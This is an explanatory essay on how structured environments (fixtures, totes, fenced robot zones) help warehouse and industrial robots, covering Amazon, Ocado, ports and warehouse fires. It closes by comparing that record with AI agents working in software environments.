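Amazon had about 15,000 robots descended from Kiva's in 2014 and more than 200,000 in 2019, when O'Brien visited. The company's count of all its robots passed one million in June 2025, spread over more than 300 sites. When GeekWire reported the millionth robot, it put the number of people in Amazon's warehouses at about 1.2 million. By November 2026 the robot count was "well over a million", according to *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026).

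Most of these robots carry things. In an earlier breakdown, Amazon counted more than 750,000 mobile robots and only "thousands" of other robotic systems. Stroh (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* that a warehouse in Kent, Washington, that can handle more than a million items a day was still using the old arrangement of pods and robots in August 2026.

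The main shelf-carrying robot there is Hercules, which still reads its position from codes on the floor and still works in a restricted area. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that only authorised specialists can enter the areas where Hercules and a stronger model, Titan, operate. Amazon has kept these restrictions while adding a forward-facing 3D camera that lets Hercules tell people, pods and other robots apart. The camera gives Hercules some of the perception that Kiva's design did without.

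In 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI system for route planning trained on records of robot movements, and said it made the fleet's travel 10% more efficient. BTW Media points out that the technical paper tests how well DeepFleet predicts where robots will go. Amazon hasn't published a comparison of warehouses with and without it.

People still do most of the work that Kiva assigned to them. They take items off the pods and restock them, although robot arms now do some of this in a few places. They also deal with damaged goods and correct the records when an item isn't where the software lists it. Amazon says robots play a role in 75% of customer orders, but this includes orders for which a robot only brought the shelf and a person did the rest. The company also says its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff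 than an earlier one.

### Robots that share the floor

Melonee Wise, chief executive of the warehouse robot maker Fetch Robotics, criticised Amazon's approach in O'Brien's article: "They have robots that live in cages." Fetch's robots were designed to work around people. They drove along ordinary warehouse aisles, and pickers put items from the shelves into containers on the robots. A customer could keep its existing shelves and didn't need to fence off the floor.

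However, the open-world problems came back. *Lessons Learned from Large-Scale Mobile Robot Deployments in Warehouse Environments* (Elliott, Raimbert and colleagues) describes the company's fleet of more than 30 robots, which helped fill 3,000 to 7,000 orders a day. The robots had trouble locating themselves because the aisles were about 60 metres long and looked the same. They also had to get through narrow, busy spaces.

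The pickers were harder to predict than the engineers had expected. In Fetch's simulator, pickers went to the nearest robot in sight, but real pickers walked past single robots to reach a cluster, where they could pick several items at once. Small differences like this had a large effect on the system. In later deployments, Fetch could give pickers a handheld or head-mounted display that showed them where to go. This made the pickers more predictable, which restored some of the structure the fence would have provided.

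Some of the trouble was in the data. The warehouse's own software might write the same shelf location as 100-2-3-6, 100236 or 100020306. There were only so many shelves, so the engineers could write rules to interpret most of these. Other errors, such as a missing product number, were much rarer and harder to resolve. The engineers decided that it wasn't worth writing code for every case, and sent those orders to people with carts. In effect, this kept part of the long tail out of the robots' work, but the warehouse still needed some workers to handle it.

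Amazon is also relaxing the separation between robots and people. The company says robots had long been difficult to use where people work, and that its Proteus robot changes this by navigating around people on its own. According to Amazon, Proteus first worked in Nashville, moving wheeled carts weighing up to 800 pounds in the area where packages leave the building.

That job still has a lot of structure. The carts have a standard shape, the floor is flat and indoors, and the people nearby are mostly trained staff. Proteus works without a fence, but much of the rest of Kiva's approach remains, including that the robot doesn't handle individual products. Proteus is still much less common than the shelf-carrying robots. According to BTW Media, it operates at 25 sites in the United States.

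In June 2026 Amazon unveiled an upgraded version that responds to conversational instructions, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The robot should be able to work beyond the loading area, where it would encounter a wider range of people and objects. It is still in a laboratory pilot, and Amazon plans to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

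## Fixtures, containers and markers

Kiva's robots only had to lift shelves, so people could do the grasping. A robot that picks up products needs to know what an object is, where it is, which way it faces and what shape it has. Factories and warehouses use several devices to supply some of this information before the robot reaches for anything.

| Device | What it does | What the robot no longer has to find out |
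|---|---|---|
| Fixture | Holds a part still in a set place, like a vice bolted to a bench | Position and orientation |
| Jig | Holds a part and guides the tool, like a block whose holes steer a drill | Where on the part to work |
| Part feeder | Turns loose parts until they all face the same way | Orientation |
| Standard container | Encloses different goods in boxes of one size | Shape, for a robot that carries the box |
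| Printed marker | Shows a camera a code at a known spot | Identity, and often position |

In a broad sense jigs and feeders are fixtures too, but engineers usually give them separate names.

Containers help some robots more than others. A typical warehouse tote (an open plastic box) measures 60 by 40 by 30 centimetres, according to *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026). A robot that carries totes can ignore their contents, but one that reaches into them still has to handle items of different shapes.

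### Turning a part without looking at it

Moulding and stamping machines often produce loose parts that face in all directions. The best-known remedy is the vibratory bowl feeder, a shaking bowl with a spiral track up its inside wall. Parts climb the track, and pins and gaps along it make any that face the wrong way fall back to the bottom and start again.

Each bowl feeder's track suits one shape of part. Goldberg, in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (1993), calls track design a "black art" and notes that redesigning a feeder for a new part can take several months of trial and error. He proposed replacing the bowl with an ordinary robot gripper that has two flat, parallel jaws and needs no camera or touch sensor. As the gripper closes on a part, the part rotates until one of its sides lies flat against a jaw. The gripper then opens, turns by a planned angle and squeezes again.

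Take a rectangular block 4 cm long and 2 cm wide, lying on a table at an unknown angle. Let θ be the angle between its long sides and the jaws. When both jaws just touch the block, the gap between them, for angles from 0° to 90°, is

d(θ) = 4 sin θ + 2 cos θ

Goldberg calls this the diameter function. The gap is 2 cm when the block lies lengthwise between the jaws (0°) and 4 cm when it lies crosswise (90°). It peaks at roughly 63°, where it equals the length of the block's diagonal, about 4.5 cm. Closing jaws can only make the gap smaller, so the block always rotates away from the peak. A block that starts below 63° ends up lengthwise, and one that starts above 63° ends up crosswise.

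The squeeze function s(θ) gives the block's angle after a squeeze:

- s(θ) = 0° if θ is between −63° and 63°
- s(θ) = 90° if θ is between 63° and 117°

The pattern then repeats every 180°, so one squeeze reduces infinitely many possible orientations to two. About 70% of starting angles lead to the lengthwise one.

The gripper then turns by 45° and squeezes again. Relative to the jaws, a block that was lengthwise is now at −45°, and a block that was crosswise is at 45°. Both angles are between −63° and 63°, so the block ends up lengthwise in either case, and its orientation is known without being measured.

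Any turn between about 27° and 63° would work, so the gripper can be up to 18° off. This margin depends on the shape, shrinking to less than 3° for a nearly square block of 2.2 by 2 cm.

For other polygons, Goldberg's algorithm works backward from the goal. It starts with the widest range of angles that a single squeeze brings to one orientation, which is about 127° for the 4 cm block. It then finds the widest range that a squeeze narrows enough to fit inside the previous one, and repeats until the range covers every starting angle that matters. For the block, one squeeze leaves two possible orientations 90° apart, which fit within 127°, so two squeezes are enough. Goldberg proved that such a plan exists for every polygonal part. The textbook section *Squeezing parts* cites a later proof that the number of squeezes grows at most in proportion to the number of sides.

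No series of squeezes can distinguish a part from the same part turned by 180°, because parallel jaws are the same after half a turn. The jaws also touch only the outline a rubber band would form around the part. A notch in one side of a square plate doesn't change that outline, so squeezing can't reveal which side has the notch.

The proof also rests on nine assumptions, which play the same role as Horswill's conditions for Polly. For example, the part must be rigid, arrive alone, lie between the jaws and slide along them without friction. A bearing on one jaw nearly removes the friction. Another assumption is that both jaws touch the part at the same moment. Goldberg admits that this almost never holds exactly, and he extends the method to let one jaw push the part first. But another machine or person must still separate a pile into single parts.

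In *Computing Fence Designs for Orienting Parts*, Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues proved that a series of fences along a conveyor belt can orient any polygonal part, and gave an algorithm for finding the shortest series. This method needs no gripper, but someone may have to move the fences when the part changes.

### Parts that fit only the right way

Product designers can also make it impossible to insert a part the wrong way. A SIM card has one cut corner, so it fits its tray in only one position. Manufacturers call this poka-yoke, Japanese for avoiding careless mistakes. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, developed the idea in the 1960s. Designers of tools for AI agents now apply it too.

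Some poka-yoke devices reveal a mistake instead of preventing it. In Shingo's best-known example, workers assembling a small switch sometimes forgot to insert one of its two springs. He had them put both springs in a dish before they started, so a spring left in the dish meant the switch was incomplete.

A similar device could make up for the blind spot in Goldberg's method. Suppose the part has an off-centre peg and the tray has a matching hole. After the squeezes, the robot lowers the part onto the tray. If the part doesn't drop in, the robot turns it by 180° and tries again. The robot only has to detect whether the part dropped, which is much easier than recognising the peg.

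This requires control over the part's design. A carmaker can add a peg to a bracket. An online shop can't add pegs to a million products from other companies, but it can choose the containers it stores them in.

### Fabric shelves and plastic totes at Amazon

Amazon keeps much of its stock in fabric versions of Kiva's pods. Their compartments are about a foot square and hold up to ten items on average, according to Amazon's *Introducing Vulcan*. People can push a row of books aside with one hand and add a book with the other. Robots have much more trouble with the compartments, which have a lip along the bottom and elastic bands across the front to keep items from falling out when the pod moves. The company's paper *Vulcan Pick* adds that the metal frame hides some items and items often hide one another.

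Vulcan is Amazon's first robot with a sense of touch, and it has separate versions for stowing and picking. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing version. One arm hooks the elastic bands out of the way. The other holds the new item between two paddles and pushes the compartment's contents aside with a thin metal plank while measuring the force. Small conveyor belts in the paddles then feed the item into the gap.

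A person and a machine prepare each item before the robot reaches the shelf. The person takes the item out of a tote, checks it and lays it on a conveyor with its shortest dimension upright. The machine then presses a foam disc onto the item and rotates it to fit the compartment. Printed markers on the robot's tools let the cameras locate the tools precisely.

The researchers analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, and people checked every outcome. The robot could either insert an item into free space or first push the contents aside to make room.

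| Outcome | Free space (about 79,800 attempts) | Contents pushed aside (about 20,200) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Not stowed, but item kept for another try | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Item dropped or damaged, or another defect | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Most of the defects were items that fell on the floor. The robot damaged something in about 1 attempt in 410. It stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

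The difference between the two middle columns suggests that crowding is a large part of the problem. But the comparison isn't controlled. The software pushed things aside only where necessary, so the compartments and items probably differed in other ways too.

The elastic bands seem to matter less. They failed to open fully in 4.8% of attempts, and 60% of those attempts succeeded anyway. The other attempts therefore succeeded about 87.2% of the time, so fixing this fault alone would probably raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point. The bands do more harm than this estimate includes, since they also obstruct the cameras and require a second arm.

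Picking from the same shelves has a different pattern of failure. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports Amazon's results for 6,561 requests in early 2025 that software had already selected as suitable for the robot. The robot tried to extract the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of attempts but only 71% of requests. In about 19% of requests, the system had trouble with the bands or couldn't find a safe way to take the item, so it passed the job to a person. A mobile robot then had to carry the whole pod to another station, which can add to congestion.

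Amazon's newer storage system, Sequoia, keeps goods in totes. *The Box Does Half the Picking* (atomsfrontier, 2026) argues that the tote makes a sense of touch unnecessary, because a camera and a suction cup are enough for a rigid box with an open top. The newsletter says the clutter problem "was designed out." It also repeats Amazon's claims that Sequoia stores incoming stock up to 75% faster and speeds up order processing by up to 25%.

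Amazon's picking data make the claim about clutter doubtful. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, used records of about 430,000 picks in which robots with suction cups took items from piles under overhead cameras. About 92% of the picks succeeded, almost the same as Vulcan's 91% per attempt, even though the items were lying on top of one another.

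The tote's advantage may be that the robot can attempt a pick more often. Vulcan has to fetch one particular item, even if it is at the back of a full compartment, whereas a robot clearing a pile can start with whichever item looks easiest.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the container, because the robots also differ in their tools, the selection of goods they handle and the jobs they do. In Sequoia, according to Huxiu, people take the ordered goods out of the totes, and a suction arm called Sparrow then consolidates what is left so that full totes go back into storage. Sequoia also brought new machinery for moving the totes, which could account for much of the gain in speed.

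A fair test would put the same goods, packed equally tightly, into pods and totes at random, and have robots fetch the same items from both. In a similar Amazon experiment on software, Hudson and colleagues randomly assigned 922 pods to one of two programs for matching items to compartments, and the better program raised the average rate from about 308 to 326 items an hour. A published randomized test of containers would be much better evidence than the speed claims for Sequoia.

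Amazon's Robin arms, which lift packages from a conveyor, succeed hardly more often than robots picking unpackaged items, even though a box or envelope gives a product a simpler shape and surface. The best hand-written rules succeeded in 92.3% of picks and a learned method in 93.7%, in tests of about 1.16 million picks each. Much of the remaining difficulty may come from overlapping objects, in which case separating them would help more than boxing them. Goldberg left separation to someone else, and in Amazon's stowing system a person does it.

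### Soft, transparent and damaged goods

A fixture can hold a bag in a set position, but it can't stop the contents from shifting. Goldberg's method assumes rigid parts, though *Orienting deformable polygonal parts without sensors* (Kristek and Shell, 2012) addresses parts that change shape. Soft goods also make touch sensing, which Vulcan depends on, less effective. In one stowing failure, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downward and slid out. The robot had trouble detecting this because the toy gave way so easily.

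A trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, shows how far fixtures can help with such goods. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes two robot arms that had to take a transparent bag from a pile and tuck it into a gap in a cardboard box. The bag held a manual and a cable, and nothing could stick up or the box wouldn't close. The arms ran a version of the π0.5 model that Siemens had trained further for this task.

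The engineers used fixtures to keep the box and the bin of bags in place, installed lights and made special fingertips for gripping plastic. They began training with few bags in the bin, all easy to reach and each with its contents settled at one end. They then removed these restrictions in stages until the bin looked as it would in production.

The final success rate was still lower than hoped. In 65% of failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag because it couldn't tell where one transparent bag ended and the next began. Poor grasps and incomplete insertion each occurred in 15% (an attempt could have several faults). The fixtures kept the box in a known position, and most of the faults involved the bag. Printing a coloured border on the bags might reduce the double picks, but it wouldn't stop a cable from ending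 up in the wrong place.

Other recent robots have similar trouble. The robot in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) picked things up and put them down successfully in 97 of 100 trials, but fitted a bag into a bin in only 8 of 20. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a humanoid that restocked bags in a shop setting went from no successes to 16 in 50 trials after its developers improved the cameras, controls and training examples. A round of learning from its own attempts raised this to 21 in 50, and a second lowered it to 11.

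Damaged goods are difficult for robots to handle because the damage can undo the preparation. A torn label may hide the barcode, and a box with an open flap no longer has a standard shape. Suction can also pull a weak box apart. In Amazon's stowing system, the person who feeds the robots, usually three robots at once, inspects the items and removes liquids and anything damaged or expired.

### The cost of changing products

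Fixtures suit long runs of the same product, because a fixture made for one product may be useless for the next. The cost of switching products, called changeover cost, includes new fixtures, programming, testing and lost production. It is spread over the units made before the next changeover, so a $20,000 changeover adds 2 cents per unit to a run of a million, but $40 per unit to a run of 500.

Making the device adaptable can reduce this cost. Goldberg's gripper can handle a new part with a new program instead of a new mechanism, and a computer can calculate the program from the part's outline. *Soft-Jig* (2021) describes a flexible jig that holds an assembly part and estimates its orientation at the same time. Standard containers largely avoid the cost because the same tote can hold shampoo one day and books the next. This matters in a warehouse with more than a million different products,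 where a fixture for each would be impractical.

Learned grasping has already made product-specific fixtures unnecessary for much ordinary picking. The robots in the study by Wang and colleagues handle products that nobody prepared them for, and Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the millions of products it sells. Picking continues to improve in fairly small steps. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports 20% fewer failures over more than two million picks in test cells.

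Whether one failure in 12 picks is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure. In a warehouse, the robot can often try again. If failures were independent, only about 1 item in 144 would fail twice, though an item that is hard to grasp once will probably be hard the second time. On an assembly line that needs 600 parts an hour, the same failure rate would mean about 50 missed parts an hour, and a fixture could easily be worth its cost.

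People will probably stay involved in picking for some time. Christina Gomez-Terry of Plus One Robotics, whose systems have made more than two billion picks, told Robotics & Automation News that human supervision is a long-term arrangement because people will keep packing boxes and pallets in every size and shape. Plus One sells supervised robots, so it has an interest in this view, but Amazon's handovers from Vulcan to its staff also support it.

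Precise placement still depends more on fixtures, and retraining robots for a new product also takes time. After recording some 900 training episodes in a laboratory, Siemens recorded 2,535 at the factory, about ten hours of robot movement. The factory stage took about two weeks. A bowl feeder can take several months, but it works reliably once finished, while the Siemens robots didn't yet work well enough. A different accessory bag would presumably need new demonstrations, and a different box would also need a new fixture.

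## Whether structure removes difficulty or moves it elsewhere

Amazon's stowing robot needs people to prepare every item and pick up whatever it drops. A sceptic could ask whether the designers of such systems have made the job easier or only handed the hard parts to other people.

### The displacement argument

The objection has three steps.

1. People have to build a structured environment, keep it in order and stop unsuitable things from getting in.
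2. While doing this, they meet the same variety that the robot no longer has to handle.
3. The total difficulty is therefore no smaller. It has moved to workers, to the owner's capital and to the boundary of the environment.

It is hard to dispute that structure takes work. Floor codes get dirty, goods fall off shelves, and some leakage gets past every fence.

The claim about variety is weaker. A roof built once over a loading yard keeps off powder snow, slush and hail for decades, and the builder never has to tell them apart. By contrast, the person who feeds Amazon's stowing robot has to inspect every item. The objection that structure moves difficulty elsewhere is therefore stronger when human effort grows with the number of tasks than when people do the work once.

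Even when work moves from a robot to a person, the total can shrink, because a task that is hard for a robot may be easy for a person. Suppose a robot drops 1 item in 100, and a worker paid $30 an hour needs two minutes to clear up each time. At 10,000 items a day, clearing up costs $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. If engineers would charge $5 million to stop the robot dropping things, the same money would pay for about 137 years of clearing up.

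Moving difficulty to where it is cheaper or safer to handle is a real gain, but it matters who has to handle it, because an arrangement that saves the owner money may be hard on a worker. Counting this as a gain also assumes that failures stay small.

### Paying for capacity before the orders arrive

Webvan, an American online grocer, is the standard example of the risk of investing heavily in automation. According to Wurman and colleagues, it spent several hundred million dollars opening a few highly automated warehouses but couldn't get its costs low enough to profit from its orders. MWPVL International's *A Supply Chain Consultant Evaluation of Kiva Systems (Amazonrobotics)* (2012) attributes the company's bankruptcy in July 2001 to the complexity of the equipment. Webvan had also expanded quickly in a young market, so the equipment may not have been the only cause.

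Mick Mountz worked at Webvan before founding Kiva. He and his co-authors listed seven drawbacks of traditional warehouse automation:

- It typically costs tens of millions of dollars.
- Most large projects take 12 to 24 months to bring into service.
- Conveyors and sorters are hard to move, and they cope badly with changes in the range of goods.
- Owners can seldom expand a system in small steps, so they buy enough capacity for several years of expected growth.
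- Workers pick orders in batches, and the owner then needs more machinery to separate the batches.
- Each product needs a fixed location.
- Staff have to keep moving products by hand as demand changes.

Most of these problems come from change rather than breakdowns. A conveyor can work perfectly and still be a bad investment if the orders don't come.

Kiva's design let an owner start small and add robots and shelves later. The founders wrote that a warehouse with 50 stations could be running within weeks. MWPVL International put a typical installation at about six months, including simulation, testing and training, which is still much faster than installing a conveyor system.

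The founders' bookseller example shows why being able to start small matters. The robots save $8,000 a day in wages on 100,000 boxes, or 8 cents a box. At that volume, a hypothetical $4 million system would pay for itself in two years of 250 working days each. With half the orders it would take four years, unless the owner could start with half the robots.

An Ocado warehouse is a larger commitment, and some of Ocado's customers have decided to close sites. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger (2025) announced that it would close three automated sites. It expected charges of about $2.6 billion because of the closures and because its automated network had not met financial expectations. Kroger said it would keep using automation where demand was dense and rely more on its shops and on delivery companies such as Instacart. It expected the changes together to improve its online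 operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. AJ Bell's *Ocado backs cash flow view but shares slump after mixed half-year* reports that the Canadian grocer Sobeys decided to close one of its three Ocado sites.

The closures made Ocado's business look stronger than it was. Revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 54% to £1,037 million, but £354 million of income came from one-off fees that partners paid to end their contracts. Excluding the closures, Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) shows revenue up 1% and adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation down from £92 million to £81 million. The fees also show that the grocers carried much of the risk of weak demand.

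Other customers are still buying from Ocado. Peachey (2026) reported in *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea* that Ocado's first site in the country opened in August. The British supermarket Asda has also signed up. Volumes at Ocado's international sites grew 27% in the half-year. At Ocado's own British grocery business, warehouse costs, including labour, were 5.7% of sales.

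The same technology can evidently do well in one place and badly in another, and much of the difference comes from how full the building is. Lucy Rumbold, an analyst quoted in Quilter Cheviot's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026), named utilisation as one of the things most of Ocado's businesses depend on. In July Ocado Group (2026) announced a new site for a European retailer that should open at just over half capacity. Until it fills up, the fixed cost per order will be almost twice what it would be in a full building.

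The owners had traded an engineering problem for a forecasting problem, because they had to guess years ahead how many people in Wisconsin or Florida would order food online. None of this suggests that the robots were bad at fetching groceries.

### Automated container terminals

If structure reliably makes work easier for machines, the benefit should be visible at container ports. They handle what may be the most successful standard container ever made, keep the public out of their yards, and have had decades to learn how to automate, since the first automated terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993.

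The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* examined whether port automation projects had achieved their objectives. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) gives the main findings. Fifty-three terminals, with about 4% of the world's capacity between them, had automated some of their work. Most of the automation was in the yard where containers wait. Only a few had automated the transport between yard and quay, and none had completely automated the cranes that load and unload ships. The automated ports were "generally not more productive" than conventional ones. Freight News reported that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more for productivity.

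The consultancy McKinsey found something similar in a 2017 survey of people in the industry. Operating costs at automated ports were 15% to 35% lower, but productivity was also 7% to 15% lower. Some automated ports earned up to one percentage point less on their capital than the industry norm of about 8%, or up to $10 million a year less on a $1 billion terminal. But respondents reported better safety, more predictable performance, and fewer disruptions from things like shift changes.

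A study by the transport research centre CENIT was more negative. The International Transport Workers' Federation quotes CENIT's director, Sergi Saurí, as seeing no evidence that full automation improves productivity. The study also found higher maintenance costs and greater exposure to cyberattacks. Unions of dockers and transport workers commissioned it, according to PortNews' *Automation?*, and they have an obvious interest in the result.

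Newer evidence makes the investments look more sensible. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* summarises a 2023 study by Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis of terminals that had automated. The terminals' managers said their most important reason for automating was safety, followed by aims such as lower handling costs and steadier performance. They had underestimated several benefits, including fewer labour disruptions, lower emissions and faster lorry turnaround. Labour savings were only marginally larger than they had expected. The managers may be inclined to defend automation because they chose it, but their answers agree with McKinsey's on safety and predictability.

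The ports that automated probably gave up some speed and spent a good deal of capital to get safer and steadier work, an exchange many owners would accept. The cranes better support the argument that structure moves difficulty elsewhere. The hardest handling remains at the edge of the structured environment, where the port meets the sea. Containers on a ship move with the water instead of staying where a machine put them, as they do in the yard, which is presumably part of why people still help to run the cranes.

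### Two warehouse fires

Ocado's software can plan around a broken robot in about a second, but it could do nothing about the robot that caught fire in Andover, in southern England, in February 2019.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the first hour from the company's own cameras.

- At 1:41 a.m. an electrical arc ignited a robot while it was charging. The automatic detection system, which sampled the air for smoke, missed the fire.
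- At 2:15 an engineer saw the flames. Staff tried to put them out themselves and did not call the fire service.
- At 2:26 the sprinklers came on. Staff then turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly.
- About an hour after ignition, staff realised that the fire was still burning, turned the sprinklers back on and called for help.

The fire burned for four days, destroyed the building and forced some residents to leave their homes. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* put the cost at £100 million and reported that the company planned to cut 400 jobs.

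The layout that suited the robots at Andover also made the fire hard to fight. The goods stood in two dense blocks, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, with robots running across the top. In a conventional warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks. The blocks at Andover were not designed for people to enter, so firefighters could not reach the fire, which was deep inside a mass of fuel.

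In a later report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the chief fire officer concluded that the firefighters could not have saved the building, given how the fire had developed. That conclusion is about their tactics, so working smoke detection and an immediate call might still have made a difference.

Some of the causes were easy to remove. Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* reported that the charger fault had set fire to a robot's plastic lid, which Ocado said "serves no practical purpose". The company removed the lids from its robots, added smoke detectors and planned more heat sensors.

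In July 2021, a fire broke out at a large Ocado warehouse in Erith, south-east London. About 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters attended the fire, which their commander called "very deep seated", according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021). The fire brigade said at that stage that the cause was unclear. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later. Ocado credited its fire-control measures, many of which it had introduced after a 2019 safety review.

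The Erith fire is some evidence that Ocado had reduced the danger and not just moved it, although the two fires are not a controlled comparison. One began at night and the other on a Friday afternoon, with hundreds of people in the building.

Conventional warehouses burn down too, and two fires are far too few to show which kind burns more often. But the Andover fire does show that a low failure rate can hide a more severe worst case. A fault in one charger would normally destroy the charger and perhaps a robot. In a dense building that people can't enter, the same fault cost £100 million, more than a very large number of dropped tins would cost.

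### What the picker's body does instead

Kiva's robots spared warehouse workers the walking but also removed the pauses that walking provided. MWPVL International reports that pickers at a Staples warehouse handled 600 to 700 order lines an hour, compared with 200 to 400 in a typical conveyor system. Eight hours at 600 lines an hour means 4,800 reaches, many of which require bending to knee height or stepping up to a high shelf.

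The design also has to account for how fast people work. Kiva guaranteed customers that their pickers would reach certain rates, and the number of robots depended on those rates. If the pickers worked much more slowly than planned, the owner had bought too many robots.

The way an owner counts injuries can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose that robots double the number of items each worker picks and raise the worker's risk of injury by 50%. Injuries per item then fall by a quarter, so the owner can truthfully report that shipping an item has become safer, even though each picker is more likely to get hurt. The difficulty has shrunk in total but has also moved onto particular people, and lowering the target for picks per hour might help them more than a better robot would.

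### Who has to adapt

Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean fitting surroundings to a machine. He doesn't object to it in itself, and calls it a sign of intelligence "to make stupidity work for you". But he warns that people may then have to adjust to the envelope, because that is the best or only way to make things work. A warehouse picker whose pace depends on when shelves arrive is a fairly literal example.

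Floridi advises noticing such adjustments early, so that people can reject the worst of them and knowingly tolerate others, especially ones that hardly matter or that are temporary while designers work on something better. An example from Floridi's *Enveloping the World* also supports the displacement argument. Financial markets are among the most enveloped environments that exist, with nearly all the relevant data machine-readable, but they still produce some of society's most pressing problems.

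In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins turns Floridi's description into a rule. He argues that people may use a machine whose reasoning they can't follow, provided they have enveloped it, which requires knowing five things about it. His examples include a program that looks for skin cancer and a driverless car.

| What people must know | Skin-cancer program | Driverless car |
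|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures of moles, mostly on fair skin | Records of driving |
| Inputs | One picture of a mole | Endless combinations of readings from many sensors |
| Function | To classify moles | To drive from one place to another |
| Outputs | "Malignant" or "not malignant" | Every turn, swerve, acceleration and stop |
| Boundaries | Pictures of moles | Almost any road, in any weather |

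The list has practical uses. Anyone who knows that the training pictures mostly showed fair skin can test the program on darker skin first, or not use it on darker skin at all. The owner of a robot vacuum can check one floor of a home and remove whatever might cause trouble, but nobody can do that for a city where a robot guides a blind person.

Robbins argues that a system with unlimited inputs can also be safe if its outputs can't do harm. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can only output legal moves. Even if someone fed it live video from security cameras all over the world, it would still only place a stone on a board. A car doesn't have this protection, because its ordinary outputs can kill people.

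Robbins concludes that using a machine is unethical if the right envelope is too difficult or expensive to build, and he applies this to driverless cars. The rule looks too strict given Waymo's record. The company can't list everything its cars will meet, yet they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. Robbins compares the car with a harmless machine, but the realistic alternative is usually a human driver. He could fairly reply that nobody had this evidence in 2019, and that other road users bore part of the risk while companies collected it.

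### Changing roads and pedestrians to suit cars

Robbins also works out what a complete envelope for driverless cars would require. Signs and lane markings would send out signals, so mud or fog could not hide them. Every vehicle would be driverless, because human drivers are unpredictable. Pedestrians and cyclists would have to stay off the road, and the cars could not leave the enveloped area.

He doubts this would be worth it. Public money would go into the new roads, and people who couldn't afford a new car would be left with crumbling old roads. If cars came to rely on sensors implanted in people, they couldn't detect anyone who refused the implant to protect their privacy. He argues that an envelope can be unethical in itself, so people should find out what a machine will need before they deploy it.

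A milder change would be to leave people on the road and ask them to behave more predictably around driverless cars. Small children, drunk people and people with dementia will not all follow this request, and they are among the people careful drivers watch most closely. The companies would also not have to do anything, while the people who have to change get little in return unless they ride in the cars.

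Clearing people off the road would not eliminate rare failures either. Motorways already exclude pedestrians and cyclists, yet Waymo's most persistent failures happened there, among cones and closed lanes.

Smaller changes to the road look more promising. A construction crew could put a radio beacon on the first cone of a closure, so that approaching cars would not have to recognise the cones. Someone would have to buy the beacons, charge them and switch them on, and cars would still need a safe response when the crew forgot. But the crew already has to put out the cones, and pedestrians would not have to do anything new.

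## What software environments provide to AI agents by default

A construction crew would have to buy, charge and switch on its beacons before a car could rely on them. Software often has the equivalent built in, because programmers needed programs to work with one another. A calendar stores each appointment with an exact start time, and any program with permission can read that time directly instead of extracting it from a screenshot.

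This is the starting point for an argument that slow progress in robotics is a poor guide to AI agents. It has four steps.

1. Robots have been slow to become dependable largely because rare situations keep reaching them.
2. A structured environment lets fewer of those situations through.
3. Software environments are structured already.
4. AI agents should therefore become dependable sooner than robots.

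The record of warehouses and robotaxis supports the second step reasonably well, at least where someone chose the restrictions carefully. The third step is harder to assess because "structured" can mean several things, and few software environments are structured in every sense.

### Bits and atoms

Roboticists often accept much of this argument. Engineers can expect data sent to a server to arrive intact, and if the call fails, they usually know the possible errors in advance and can write a response to each. A robot trying to press a light switch may not be able to detect whether the light came on, or even whether it pressed the switch. But some roboticists add that software's advantage shrinks as it gets more involved with the outside world. Developers of an agent that orders taxis or answers customers end up building much the same logging and simulation tools as a robotics company.

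In *Agents are Robots Too* (2025), Jesse Hu, who worked at Waymo and then joined a company that makes training data for coding agents, extends the comparison by describing APIs and terminals (windows for typing commands) as an agent's body. When a self-driving car turns its steering wheel, it has to measure how far it actually turned and correct any difference from the planned turn. An agent that runs a long command and sees no output until the end lacks this feedback, so it can't tell a slow program from a stuck one. Agents also increasingly work in places that don't reset between tasks, such as an office with half-finished files and conversations.

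Even so, Hu considers coding an unusually favourable place to start, as driving was for robotics, because both come with ready-made controls and a record of what happened. He expects work that needs a whole desktop to be harder. On one slide, he reported that agents could complete 2.5% of real freelance-style projects and compared this with self-driving in 2015, but agents have improved a great deal since that measurement.

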